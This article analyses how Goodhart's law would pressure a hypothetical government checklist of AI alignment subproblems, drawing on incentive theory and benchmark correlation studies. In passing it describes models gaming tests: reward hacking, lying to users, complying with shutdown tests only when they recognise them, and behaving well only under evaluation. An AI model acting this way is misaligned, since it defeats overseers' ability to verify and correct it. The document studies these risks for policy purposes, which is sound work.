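# Goodhart pressure on an official checklist of AI alignment subproblems

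## What an official alignment checklist would be and why it would invite gaming

An official alignment checklist is a proposed form of AI regulation that would require developers to solve every problem on a government list of unsolved safety problems before anyone could continue training more powerful AI models. It is part of a wider debate over whether governments should halt the development of the most advanced AI and, if so, what should end the halt. As of early December 2026, no government has adopted such a list. If one did, it would likely face a problem that regulators in other fields have often met, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure tends to stop measuring well once people make it a target.

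Frontier training means training AI models at or beyond the capability of the best existing ones. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) more fully defines a frontier model as one that comes close to or exceeds the average capability of the most capable existing models, and that also differs from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. No inspector could enforce that definition as it stands, so drafters of laws and treaties tend to count the arithmetic operations that go into training a model. This count is only a partial measure of capability, since better data and algorithms let developers get more out of the same number of operations.

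Alignment is the work of making an AI system behave as intended and stay open to human correction. It is a problem because an automated process, rather than a programmer, sets the hundreds of billions of numbers that determine a modern model's behaviour. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can then adjust those numbers by hand to give the model a particular goal. Researchers break the problem into subproblems such as reward hacking, where a model earns a high training score without doing the intended task. A checklist would name several subproblems and give each a pass condition, which is the written test that decides whether the item counts as solved.

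Regulators in some hazardous industries, such as nuclear power, instead ask the operator for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The operator chooses the argument, and a reviewer judges whether it holds up. With a checklist, the government chooses the questions beforehand, so the reviewer has less to judge. A pass condition on a checklist might also require a safety case, though specialists disagree about how much a safety case can establish for AI.

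### Halts that end on a condition

A halt can be permanent, end on a set date, or end when a stated condition holds. The last kind is a conditional halt, and a checklist is one way to specify the condition.

The case for conditions is largely practical. If developers stop only when a model turns out to be dangerous, they stop later, so safety researchers have stronger models to study, and nobody has to give up anything today. Most people can accept a rule against building very dangerous systems, but far fewer will accept a flat ban on everything above a certain size. However, a flat ban is simpler, so it gives a company less to manipulate.

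Alaga and Schuett gave the idea an early detailed form. In their scheme, developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design biological weapons. When a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it, other developers hear of the failure and pause work on similar models, and researchers investigate and add safeguards. Work resumes only once the model reaches certain "safety thresholds". A checklist would define those thresholds, which Alaga and Schuett leave mostly unspecified. They suggest that the bar for restarting might be higher than the bar for stopping, with harder and more varied tests, and they expect each case to require holistic judgment and discretion. Each developer decides when to restart in the voluntary version of the scheme, while a regulator decides in the version with legal force.

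Later proposals called for a wider halt, with vaguer conditions for ending it. In May 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction by default, published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. It describes a worldwide moratorium, possibly lasting decades, that would stay in force until researchers have robust solutions to the technical problems of keeping powerful AI from causing catastrophe. MIRI adds that it is not yet aware of all of those problems, which makes it hard to turn them into a checklist.

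The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, has 71,390 signatures. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is strong public buy-in and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Neither condition specifies a problem to solve or a test to pass. A month later, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a limit low enough to prohibit retraining DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. They suggest possible conditions for ending the restrictions, including a field of alignment research with a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that its methods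 work. They say that the details remain open to debate and that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

Finke (2026) comes closest to proposing an official checklist, in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how a limit on frontier AI should end. Finke looked for precedents in arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once its purpose was met. One option Finke imagines for AI is a council of experts that would judge solutions to a list of problems "akin to the Millennium Prize Problems", the seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

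The comparison with mathematics is attractive but imperfect, because mathematicians agree on what a proof is and no equivalent exists for a claim such as "this model reports honestly". Some researchers hope to prove safety properties of AI systems mathematically, but many developers treat that as intractable. Finke says a good exit condition should be accurate, meaning that it tracks the real level of risk, and verifiable, meaning that everyone can tell when it holds. Conditions that do better on one generally do worse on the other. Finke rates a fixed time limit high on verifiability and low on accuracy, and progress in safety research high on accuracy but only medium on verifiability. A checklist is an attempt to make that progress easier to verify, and the worry about gaming is that this would make it a less accurate measure of risk. Finke does not recommend a particular list, and would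 instead give a new organisation five years to work out the conditions for lifting a limit that would already be in force.

### What governments have so far

The frontier AI laws enacted by California, New York and Illinois differ from an official alignment checklist. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as centring on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A company must publish its plans and tell the state when something goes wrong, but it does not have to show that it has solved any alignment problem.

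*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) lists three serious US federal bills on frontier AI, none of them law. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. The strongest is the SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors promise "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). It would require models to meet government safety standards and let officials hold companies to a limit on how fast capabilities grow. Those standards could become a checklist, but nobody has written them yet, and most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

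The FRONTIER Act comes closest to setting an official pass condition. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July version, which its sponsor has since revised, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a company's development of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the company met them or the risk had passed. An order would cover one model at one company, and a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. A checklist would set conditions for further development across the whole industry and would have no expiry date.

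Six companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for technical safety controls in place by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledges are voluntary and the standards are internal. The halts in frontier training during 2026 were also the companies' own decisions.

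### From research agendas to a sample checklist

Lists of alignment subproblems have existed for a decade. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, set out five: avoiding harmful side effects, avoiding reward hacking, overseeing a system when human feedback is expensive, exploring safely, and coping when conditions differ from those in training. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) grouped the field's problems under robustness, monitoring, alignment and the safety of the wider systems in which people use AI. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) listed 18 challenges and more than 200 research questions. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute published an agenda for its Alignment Project that sorts open problems by discipline, from complexity theory to cognitive science,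 to attract researchers from outside the field. The institute offered grants for work on these problems, but the agenda did not make permission to train a model depend on solving them.

All of these are research agendas, meant to tell other researchers what is worth working on, and a loose description is good enough for that purpose. *Concrete Problems* suggests experiments for each of its five problems but gives no score at which a problem would count as solved. The lists also differ considerably. The five problems of 2016 include neither interpretability nor acceptance of shutdown, so a government that had turned that list into law would have left out two things that many alignment researchers now treat as central.

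The six items below make up a sample checklist, an illustration that no official body has proposed.

| Item | What solving it would mean |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The model does the intended task and does not exploit flaws in how people score it |
| Honest reporting | The model tells users and developers the truth about what it did, what it failed to do and what it knows |
| Interpretability | Researchers can work out from a model's internals why it acts as it does, well enough to predict what it will do |
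| Oversight of work people cannot check | People can catch errors and sabotage in work too long or too difficult for them to verify directly |
| Acceptance of correction and shutdown | The model lets authorised people change, retrain or stop it, and does not work around them |
| Good behaviour in new situations | The conduct that developers saw in training and testing carries over to circumstances they did not test |

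None of the six was close to solved when Scher and colleagues wrote in late 2025. They observed that models exploited unintended solutions and lied to users despite their developers' best efforts. They also observed that nobody could say with certainty why a model made a given choice or how it would act outside the situations it was trained on.

Someone would still have to turn each line in the table's right-hand column into a test with a pass condition, and there are many ways to do that. Here are two for reward hacking, with invented numbers.

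| | Lax pass condition | Strict pass condition |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as reward hacking | Editing or deleting the tests that score the model's code | Any way of scoring well without doing the task, including ways nobody listed beforehand |
| Who writes the tasks | The developer, from a public collection | An outside body, which keeps them secret and replaces them after use |
| Kinds of task | Short programming exercises | Programming, research and office work, including tasks that take days |
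| Limit | At most 3 cases in 300 tasks | No confirmed case in 30,000 tasks |
| Which model | A version the developer picks | The version the developer will use or sell, and again after each major update |
| Number of attempts | Unlimited, and the best one counts | Few, and the regulator sees every result |

A developer who met either version could announce that reward hacking was solved. But a perfect run on 300 tasks would show only, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1%. For a model that handles a million tasks a day, that could mean up to 10,000 hacks a day. A clean run on 30,000 tasks lowers the bound to about one in 10,000, or 100 hacks a day, and even that holds only if the test tasks resemble the real ones. The strict version also requires somebody to recognise hacks that nobody listed beforehand, across 30,000 pieces of work, some of them days long, which raises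 the problem in the fourth item on the checklist. It might also be impossible to pass, in which case the conditional halt would be permanent.

Details like these can reverse a result. Finke recounts a test of resistance to misuse, in which a team gave testers strong incentives to make an AI system produce harmful output. After 3,000 combined hours, many testers had succeeded on some of the ten test cases, but none had succeeded on all of them. The team then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had found strategies that worked on all ten. If the pass condition had been that no tester succeeds on all ten cases in 3,000 hours of testing, the system would have been certified before the public test.

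### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law originated in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, in which Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, half-jokingly remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The authorities had hoped to steer the economy using a stable statistical relationship between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates, but the relationship broke down in the early 1970s.

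The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion at about the same time from studying how governments evaluate social programmes, and went further. He argued that the more weight a number carries in decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, teachers who must raise test scores teach to the test, so the scores become a worse measure of learning and the pupils also learn less. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities, gave the idea its familiar wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Alaga and Schuett repeat it in their discussion of pausing.

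Strathern's version is the most quotable but probably too strong, since exam results still carry some information in countries where everyone crams. Estimating how much information survives requires formal models and data. The older versions are more useful for thinking about a checklist. In Goodhart's case, banks and borrowers adjusted to new rules, and nobody had to cheat. Gaming in this broad sense means meeting a pass condition without achieving its purpose, which a company can do without breaking any rule or even intending to. Alaga and Schuett warn that developers might, "intentionally or not", run their tests in a way that keeps their models below the danger threshold. Campbell's version adds that the damage can extend to the research itself.

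### Where the pressure would act

The easiest part of a checklist to game is the wording of its items. Definition narrowing means rewording an item so that existing results satisfy it, as in the first row of the reward-hacking table. A company whose models no longer delete tests but still find subtler ways to score well has a strong incentive to argue in the drafting committee that "reward hacking" properly means deleting tests. The argument could be sincere, since narrow definitions are easier to verify, which regulators also like. Broad terms can be gamed in a different way. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, outside assessors would judge whether a company achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as mitigation adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company could meet that standard either by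 making the model safer or by making a better case for its benefits.

Once the wording is settled, developers can game the evidence instead, by training a model to do well on the known tests or by choosing which results to submit. Suppose a model that ought to fail has a 5% chance of passing by luck. A developer who submits 20 such variants, with independent results, has a 64% chance that at least one passes. The model that passes may also not be the one customers get. Alaga and Schuett note that the version of GPT-4 that outside testers examined in 2023 differed from the one OpenAI released. Some of the evidence may also show real progress that isn't specific to safety. Training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it both better behaved and more useful, so a company can present the same work as a safety result or as a product improvement. Safetywashing means presenting gains in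 general capability, or ordinary work, as progress in safety.

A checklist would also change the direction of research, though less visibly. Alaga and Schuett thought extra time for safety research might be one of the main benefits of a pause. Under a checklist, managers would have strong reasons to spend that time on the listed items, and within each item on whatever improves the test results. A researcher with a promising idea about an unlisted problem would compete for computing power with colleagues whose success would let the company resume its main business. This crowding might be harmless if the list were complete and the tests were good, but neither is likely at the start.

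The choice of items would also come under pressure. If MIRI is right that nobody yet knows all the problems, a list written today has gaps and will need additions later. By then companies will have spent heavily on the existing items, and they will complain, with some justice, that the government is changing the requirements. If nobody makes progress on an item, some people will propose dropping it. But Finke points out that some parties may want to keep a limit in place even after safe development becomes possible. They would have reason to push for items that no one can ever pass.

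All of this is worse for a checklist than for a research agenda because developers can't restart until the checklist is complete. If reward hacking stayed unsolved for another ten years, researchers following an agenda would write more papers about it, but a checklist would hold up every frontier developer's next model. Alaga and Schuett estimate that even a pause much shorter than a worldwide moratorium could cost a developer millions or even billions of dollars in revenue. Finke expects firms to put substantial effort into satisfying an exit condition whatever its purpose. Requiring all six items to pass strengthens the incentive. Once five have passed, the whole value of restarting depends on the last one, which is likely to be the one that researchers understand least and whose pass condition is easiest to dispute.

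The regulator may not reliably prevent gaming. Alaga and Schuett expect companies to lobby for weaker requirements, and think a government might want its officials to interpret their mandate in industry's favor. A country that fears falling behind a rival also has reason to treat an item as solved. A mistaken pass could do more harm than a mistaken claim in a journal, which other researchers can correct later. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure.

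The same prize could also fund a lot of real research, which is the best argument for having a checklist. Alaga and Schuett argue that one benefit of pausing is that developers who want to avoid pauses will invest more in safety research and share what they learn. A company that stands to gain billions from solving interpretability will hire people to solve it. But it will also hire people to look for easier ways to meet the pass condition, and they will probably get results sooner.

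## What incentive theory predicts

A company that must pass a checklist divides its effort among solving the listed problems, finding easier ways to pass, and working on problems that aren't on the list. Economists and computer scientists have built simple mathematical models of choices like this. The models show which way an incentive shifts effort and what could reverse the shift.

### Four ways a measure can fail

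*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people usually lump together. All four could affect the sample checklist.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A score is true quality plus error, so picking the highest score also selects for error. Suppose a developer trains 50 versions of a model and submits the one with the fewest recorded reward hacks. Its low count is partly luck, and it will probably hack more often on fresh tasks, though it is still likely to be better than average. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out how much of a very high score reflects true quality when quality and error are both normally distributed. If the two are independent and quality has four times the variance of error, about 80% of the winner's lead over the average reflects true quality. *Embedded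 Agency* (2019), an introduction to the theory of AI agents that are part of the world they act on, describes this as the easiest kind of Goodhart effect to beat, because a statistician can discount high scores by their expected error.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but stops tracking it at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. The checklist item most exposed to this problem is probably oversight of work that people cannot check. With ordinary models, when reviewers find fewer errors, the work is usually better. But if reviewers find no errors, the work might be flawless or it might be too difficult for them to follow, and the score would be the same. *Embedded Agency* rates extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than other kinds, since behaviour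 changes sharply as a system grows, and tests on weaker models give little warning.

Causal Goodhart occurs when people change a measure without affecting what made it informative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI systems trained against imperfect scores, uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a scoring program may learn to reward length. Developers who select for high scores then get longer answers that are no better. The same could happen with honest reporting. If honest models tend to write long accounts of what went wrong, officials might require a minimum length, and developers would train their models to write more.

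Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. The best-known example, which may be a legend, is the bounty that British officials in colonial India offered for dead cobras, which led some people to breed cobras. Similarly, if a checklist gave developers credit for each type of reward hacking they eliminated, they could earn more credit by starting with a model full of hacks that are easy to remove. The model can also be the adversary. If it has learned to recognise a standard shutdown test, it could comply during the test and resist shutdown elsewhere. The models in the 2022 study were too weak for this, and according to the study, its results might break down once models were capable of it.

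Running more test tasks reduces the noise behind regressional Goodhart. It does little about the extremal, causal and adversarial forms, because adding tasks to a test that measures the wrong thing only measures that thing more precisely.

### When a stricter test makes things worse

Another natural response to a noisy test is to raise the pass mark. Whether this works depends on how often the test makes very large errors. A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values, though rare, are much more common than under a normal distribution, as is true of wealth but not of height.

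Here is an example with invented numbers. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are safe and score about 90 on a test. The other 9,900 are unsafe and score about 50. One test in 500 breaks, perhaps because of a bug in the grading software or a leaked answer key, and gives the model 100 whatever it did. With a pass mark of 80, all 100 safe models pass along with about 20 unsafe ones, so 83% of the models that pass are safe. A cautious regulator then raises the pass mark to 98. Now only the 20 or so models whose tests broke pass, and about 1% of those are safe, the same as if the regulator had chosen models at random.

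El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove general results of this kind. In one of their cases, true quality lies between 0 and 1, and the error is heavy-tailed and independent of quality. As people select an ever smaller top fraction by score, average quality rises, peaks, and then falls back to its level without selection. They suggest, as a rough limit, that if the correlation between score and quality is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, which is high for social science, the limit is about half the candidates. With 0.99 it is the top 14%, and safely picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. The problem is much milder when errors are normally distributed, because the correlation among top scorers then falls very slowly.

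A checklist's pass marks act as thresholds. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how the average true value of everything scoring above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. It proves that if the error in the score is independent of true value and has much heavier tails, the average ends up no better than with no threshold. If the error is independent and its tails are light enough, and true value has no upper limit, the average rises without limit.

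The weakest assumption is that error is independent of quality. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the worst candidates also have the heaviest-tailed errors, and strict selection pushes average quality below the unselected level, without limit. Something similar is plausible for alignment, because a test might badly overrate a deceptive model while scoring an honest one roughly correctly. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example where quality and error are linked and quality falls faster when the error has lighter tails, so checking the tails alone is not enough.

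Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are programs that score AI answers during training, and found scores mostly consistent with light tails. This is mildly reassuring, but both models were small and scored text, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably do depend on quality.

Imperfect measures can still be useful. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing an imperfect goal will cause a catastrophe unless people specify the goal in enormous detail. It also shows that, under a mild condition, even a crude goal improves results if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, a result it calls Goldilocks' law.

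### Effort on listed and unlisted problems

The results on tails concern selection among models that already exist. A checklist would also affect what researchers work on. The standard theory of this effect is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which starts from the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drop creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test, and argued that a fixed salary would be better.

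A small version of the model works for an AI developer. The developer chooses effort e₁ on listed problems and e₂ on unlisted ones to maximise

(w + m)e₁ + m·e₂ − (e₁² + e₂²)/2 − g·e₁·e₂

Here w is the reward for progress toward passing, and m is the developer's own concern for safety, which applies equally to both kinds of work. The squared terms make each extra unit of effort cost more than the last. The final term contains g, which measures how far the two efforts compete for the same researchers and chips. At the best choice, the benefit of a little more of either effort equals its cost, so e₁ + g·e₂ = w + m and e₂ + g·e₁ = m. Solving these gives

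e₁ = (w + m − g·m)/(1 − g²) and e₂ = (m − g(w + m))/(1 − g²)

The table sets m = 1 and g = 0.5 and raises the reward.

| Reward w | Listed effort e₁ | Unlisted effort e₂ | Sum | Weaker of the two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

At a reward of 1, the developer stops all work on unlisted problems, even though it cares about them as much as it did at the start. Every hour of a good researcher's time now earns more when spent on listed problems.

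Whether this is good depends on how the two kinds of work combine. If safety is their sum, the list helps, because total effort rises by half. If safety depends on the weaker of the two, as it would if a failure in either could cause a catastrophe, the list does harm, and a stronger reward does more harm. In the middle case, safety is their product, so each kind of work is worth more when there is more of the other. A small reward then helps and a large one does harm, and the reward for passing a real checklist would not be small.

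Holmström and Milgrom prove that the best reward for the measured task can even be zero. This happens when both tasks draw on one pool of attention and the job is worthless if the unmeasured task gets none. They use this result to explain why homeowners seldom pay contractors a bonus for finishing on time, since the contractor would hurry and be less careful about details. MIT Sloan reports that Holmström advised managers, "Don't incentivize competing tasks".

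Supporters of a checklist usually argue that every item must pass because one unsolved problem could be enough for a disaster. If they believe this about the listed problems, they should probably believe it about the unlisted ones too, and in that case the model predicts harm.

The competition between the two efforts is also an assumption and could be wrong. Interpretability tools that a developer builds to pass one item might make unlisted problems easier to study, which the model represents with a negative g. With g = −0.5, raising the reward from 0 to 1 lifts listed effort from 2 to 3.33 and unlisted effort from 2 to 2.67, so the list helps on any of the three views of safety. When g is positive, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula implies that rewarding listed work is worthwhile as long as the next unit of unlisted work is worth less than 1/g times the next unit of listed work, or less than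 twice as much when g is 0.5. They also suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people. For AI, that could mean funding unlisted research through grants to people whose income doesn't depend on the checklist.

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the same reasoning to an AI system, treating it as the worker and its training scores as the pay. They prove that a system with a fixed amount of effort will put too little into whatever its evaluation leaves out. The gap grows as systems get more tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs that might interact badly and 100 tools make 4,950, so evaluation that grows only in proportion to the number of tools will cover a shrinking share of what can go wrong. Wang and Huang reach that conclusion by assuming that some fixed fraction of pairs matters, but a list written for chatbots would presumably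 become less complete as developers turned to agents.

### Errors when every item must pass

Even an honest developer can fail the checklist because the tests are imperfect. Suppose each of the six verdicts is correct 95% of the time and the mistakes are independent. The probability that all six are correct is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, so a model that should pass every item fails at least one about a quarter of the time. If mistakes tend to occur together because the same graders judge every item, the probability that all six are correct is higher than 74% but can't exceed 95%. For six independent verdicts to all be correct 95% of the time, each would have to be correct about 99.1% of the time.

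The list is very good at stopping models that have solved none of the six problems, but much less good at stopping models that have solved all but one. If a model has a 5% chance of mistakenly passing the test for each problem it hasn't solved, it passes the whole list about once in 64 million attempts when it has solved none, and about 4% of the time when only one is unsolved.

Retries change this, as they did for the developer with 20 variants, who had a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of a lucky pass on one test. If a developer can keep the items it has passed and retry only the others, a model that has solved nothing passes all six within 20 attempts about 7% of the time. If the model must pass all six in the same attempt, the chance falls to about one in 3 million. The stricter rule is a small burden on an honest developer, since a model that has solved everything still passes within three attempts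 98% of the time.

Attempts are rarely fully independent, because the same model tends to get similar results on the same tasks. But a regulator who uses fresh tasks each time to guard against leaks also gives the developer another chance to pass by luck. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) makes the underlying point that any verdict rests on a finite sample, so a model that fails on one sample may pass on another.

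Singh and colleagues also prove that checklists have a weakness that does not depend on luck. A regulator who sees only a model's outputs cannot design licences that attract every compliant company and no others unless every random mixture of failing models also fails. A checklist usually breaks this condition, even when each item satisfies it alone. Suppose the limits are 3% for reward hacking and 3% for false reports. One model hacks in 5% of tasks and never makes false reports, while another makes false reports in 5% and never hacks. Both fail. A service that sends each task to one of the two at random hacks in 2.5% of tasks and makes false reports in 2.5%, so it passes both items, although 5% of its work is bad. A regulator can close this gap by tightening the combined standard, but that would exclude some companies that meet every item.

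### When a measure draws out real work

Developers won't necessarily game a test just because gaming it is easier than real work, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) show in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*. They imagine a student with an exam and homework. An hour of cheating adds 3 points to the exam, an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework, and an hour of studying adds 2 points to each. If only the exam or only the homework counted, the student would earn more by cheating or copying than by studying. But matching the gains from an hour of studying on both would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in total. Studying is therefore the student's best plan if the teacher gives the exam and homework similar weight.

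Kleinberg and Raghavan extend this to any number of activities and scores. If dishonest effort can match honest effort on every score with less total effort, no sensible grading rule will produce honest effort. Otherwise, a simple weighted sum of the scores will. The lesson for a checklist is to pick items that the same real progress would improve together but that need separate tricks to fake. For example, if a piece of research helped equally with all six sample items, it would be a better use of effort than the tricks as long as it raised each item by more than one-sixth as much as the same effort spent on faking that item alone.

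This argument is the best theoretical reply to pessimism about checklists, and it still partly holds when pass marks replace grades. Suppose a student needs 12 points on each of the exam and the homework. Studying for 6 hours is enough to pass both, while cheating on the exam and copying the homework take 4 hours each, or 8 in total. But if the student has already passed the homework, cheating on the exam takes 4 hours and studying still takes 6. Letting developers keep their passes and retry only the subproblems they failed therefore weakens the incentive for real work, and also gives them more chances to pass by luck.

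The reply fails if one trick works on every item. A model that behaves well only when it can tell it is being tested might pass all six items at once. In the classroom example, that would be a form of cheating worth 3 points on both the exam and the homework, so no choice of weights could make studying the better option.

Kleinberg and Raghavan also assume that the evaluator knows how much each kind of effort raises each score. Teachers have a rough idea of this, but officials would mostly be guessing at the start. They would need to know how much a month of interpretability research raises the results on each item, compared with a month of training against the test. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to pass/fail decisions and to people who don't fully understand the rule used to judge them. That is closer to the situation of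 a developer facing secret tests, but the paper doesn't provide the estimates officials would need.

### The missing numbers

Theory alone can't establish the size of any of these effects, and sometimes the direction depends on the size. In the developer's model, changing g from 0.5 to −0.5 turns a harmful list into a helpful one, and the value of g can't be derived from first principles. Applying the results on tails requires knowing how a test's errors are distributed, but as Majka and El-Mhamdi point out, in real settings nobody observes either the true goal or the error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimising a measure starts to do harm, so developers need a limit on optimisation before they reach it. Even if such a point exists, a regulator can't tell from theory alone whether a particular pass mark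 is above or below it.

More realistic models may not help much. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, consider the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would end in human extinction. They treat how much optimisation this would take as a separate question, and suspect that a model rich enough to test even the claim itself would be too complicated to solve. The effects of a checklist should be easier to study. Researchers can rerun a test on fresh tasks to see how much a high score drops, and they can count the people and chips a company moves from one problem to another.

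## Statistical studies of whether safety scores measure safety

Researchers can already check one part of the theory against data. They have published many benchmarks meant to measure some aspect of safety, and have run dozens of models on them. Each benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. If a safety score rises whenever models become more capable, a developer can improve it without doing any safety work.

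*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic test of whether safety scores measure safety. It found that around half of the safety benchmarks examined were closely correlated with general capability.

### One capability score for each model

Ren and colleagues started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary capability benchmarks, on subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had the same average and spread, then found the weighted combination of benchmarks that varies most from model to model, which statisticians call the first principal component. It captured about 71% of the variation in the rescaled scores, so a single number per model summarises most of what the 12 benchmarks show. Mixtral 8x22B had the highest number, 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B had the lowest, −7.56.

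They then calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' ranking on this capability score and their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 0.4 as low. For comparison, their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average.

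The table gives some of their results for chat models. Higher scores always mean safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Correct answers about long passages (used in oversight research) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising what people consider right and wrong | 0.82 |
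| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would like | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Correct answers to graduate-level science questions (used in oversight research) | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| RuLES Red Team | Keeping to a rule when a user tries to get around it | 0.16 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get harmful answers | −0.31 |
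| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

A benchmark's name is a poor guide to how strongly its scores correlate with capability. TruthfulQA and the sycophancy test could both plausibly measure honest reporting, but they are near opposite ends of the table. The correlation can differ even within one benchmark. For HaluEval, which tests whether models recognise made-up information, it is 0.89 for dialogues but only 0.18 for question answering.

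The scoring rule also affects whether a test measures calibration or accuracy. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model gives 60% confidence for every answer and is right 60% of the time, while another always gives 100% confidence and is right 90% of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated, but it does worse on the Brier score, a common measure that averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome. It scores 0.24 and the second model scores 0.10, where lower is better. The Brier score is the sum of calibration error, which is 0 for the first model and 0.01 for the second, and another term that shrinks as accuracy rises. Across the chat models, Ren and colleagues found that performance on the Brier score had a 0.96 correlation with accuracy, compared with only 0.20 for performance on calibration error alone, so a regulator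 who used the Brier score to test honest reporting would mostly be testing knowledge.

### Passing by scaling alone

Suppose the honest-reporting item on the sample checklist required 80% on TruthfulQA, and a developer's best model scored 60%. Normally the developer could raise the score by training a bigger model, without working on honesty. A halt would prevent that, but better data and training methods would probably still raise the score of a model of the permitted size. The halt would then reward the kind of progress it was meant to stop, and when it ended, developers would have better methods ready for their next large training run. A developer could also truthfully complain that the regulator was forbidding the one training run that would meet its requirement.

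Ren and colleagues found the same problem in research on overseeing work that people cannot check. Researchers in this area often used GPQA and QuALITY, which behaved like capability benchmarks. The study left out transparency, which includes interpretability, because that area had no well-established benchmarks.

Items at the other end of the table would require targeted work, since scaling makes the scores worse. But a model can most easily score well on WMDP by having very little knowledge. A developer could pass with a model too weak to be useful, so the regulator would also have to set a minimum level of competence.

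### Objections and replies

A property that improves with scale can still be a real safety property. For example, a model that understands instructions better probably causes fewer accidents. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a summary on the forum LessWrong, accepts that some safety properties improve with scale. The team hopes for training methods that would make as many safety properties as possible improve with capability. The summary argues that capability researchers will deliver these improvements anyway, so safety researchers should work on the problems that will remain.

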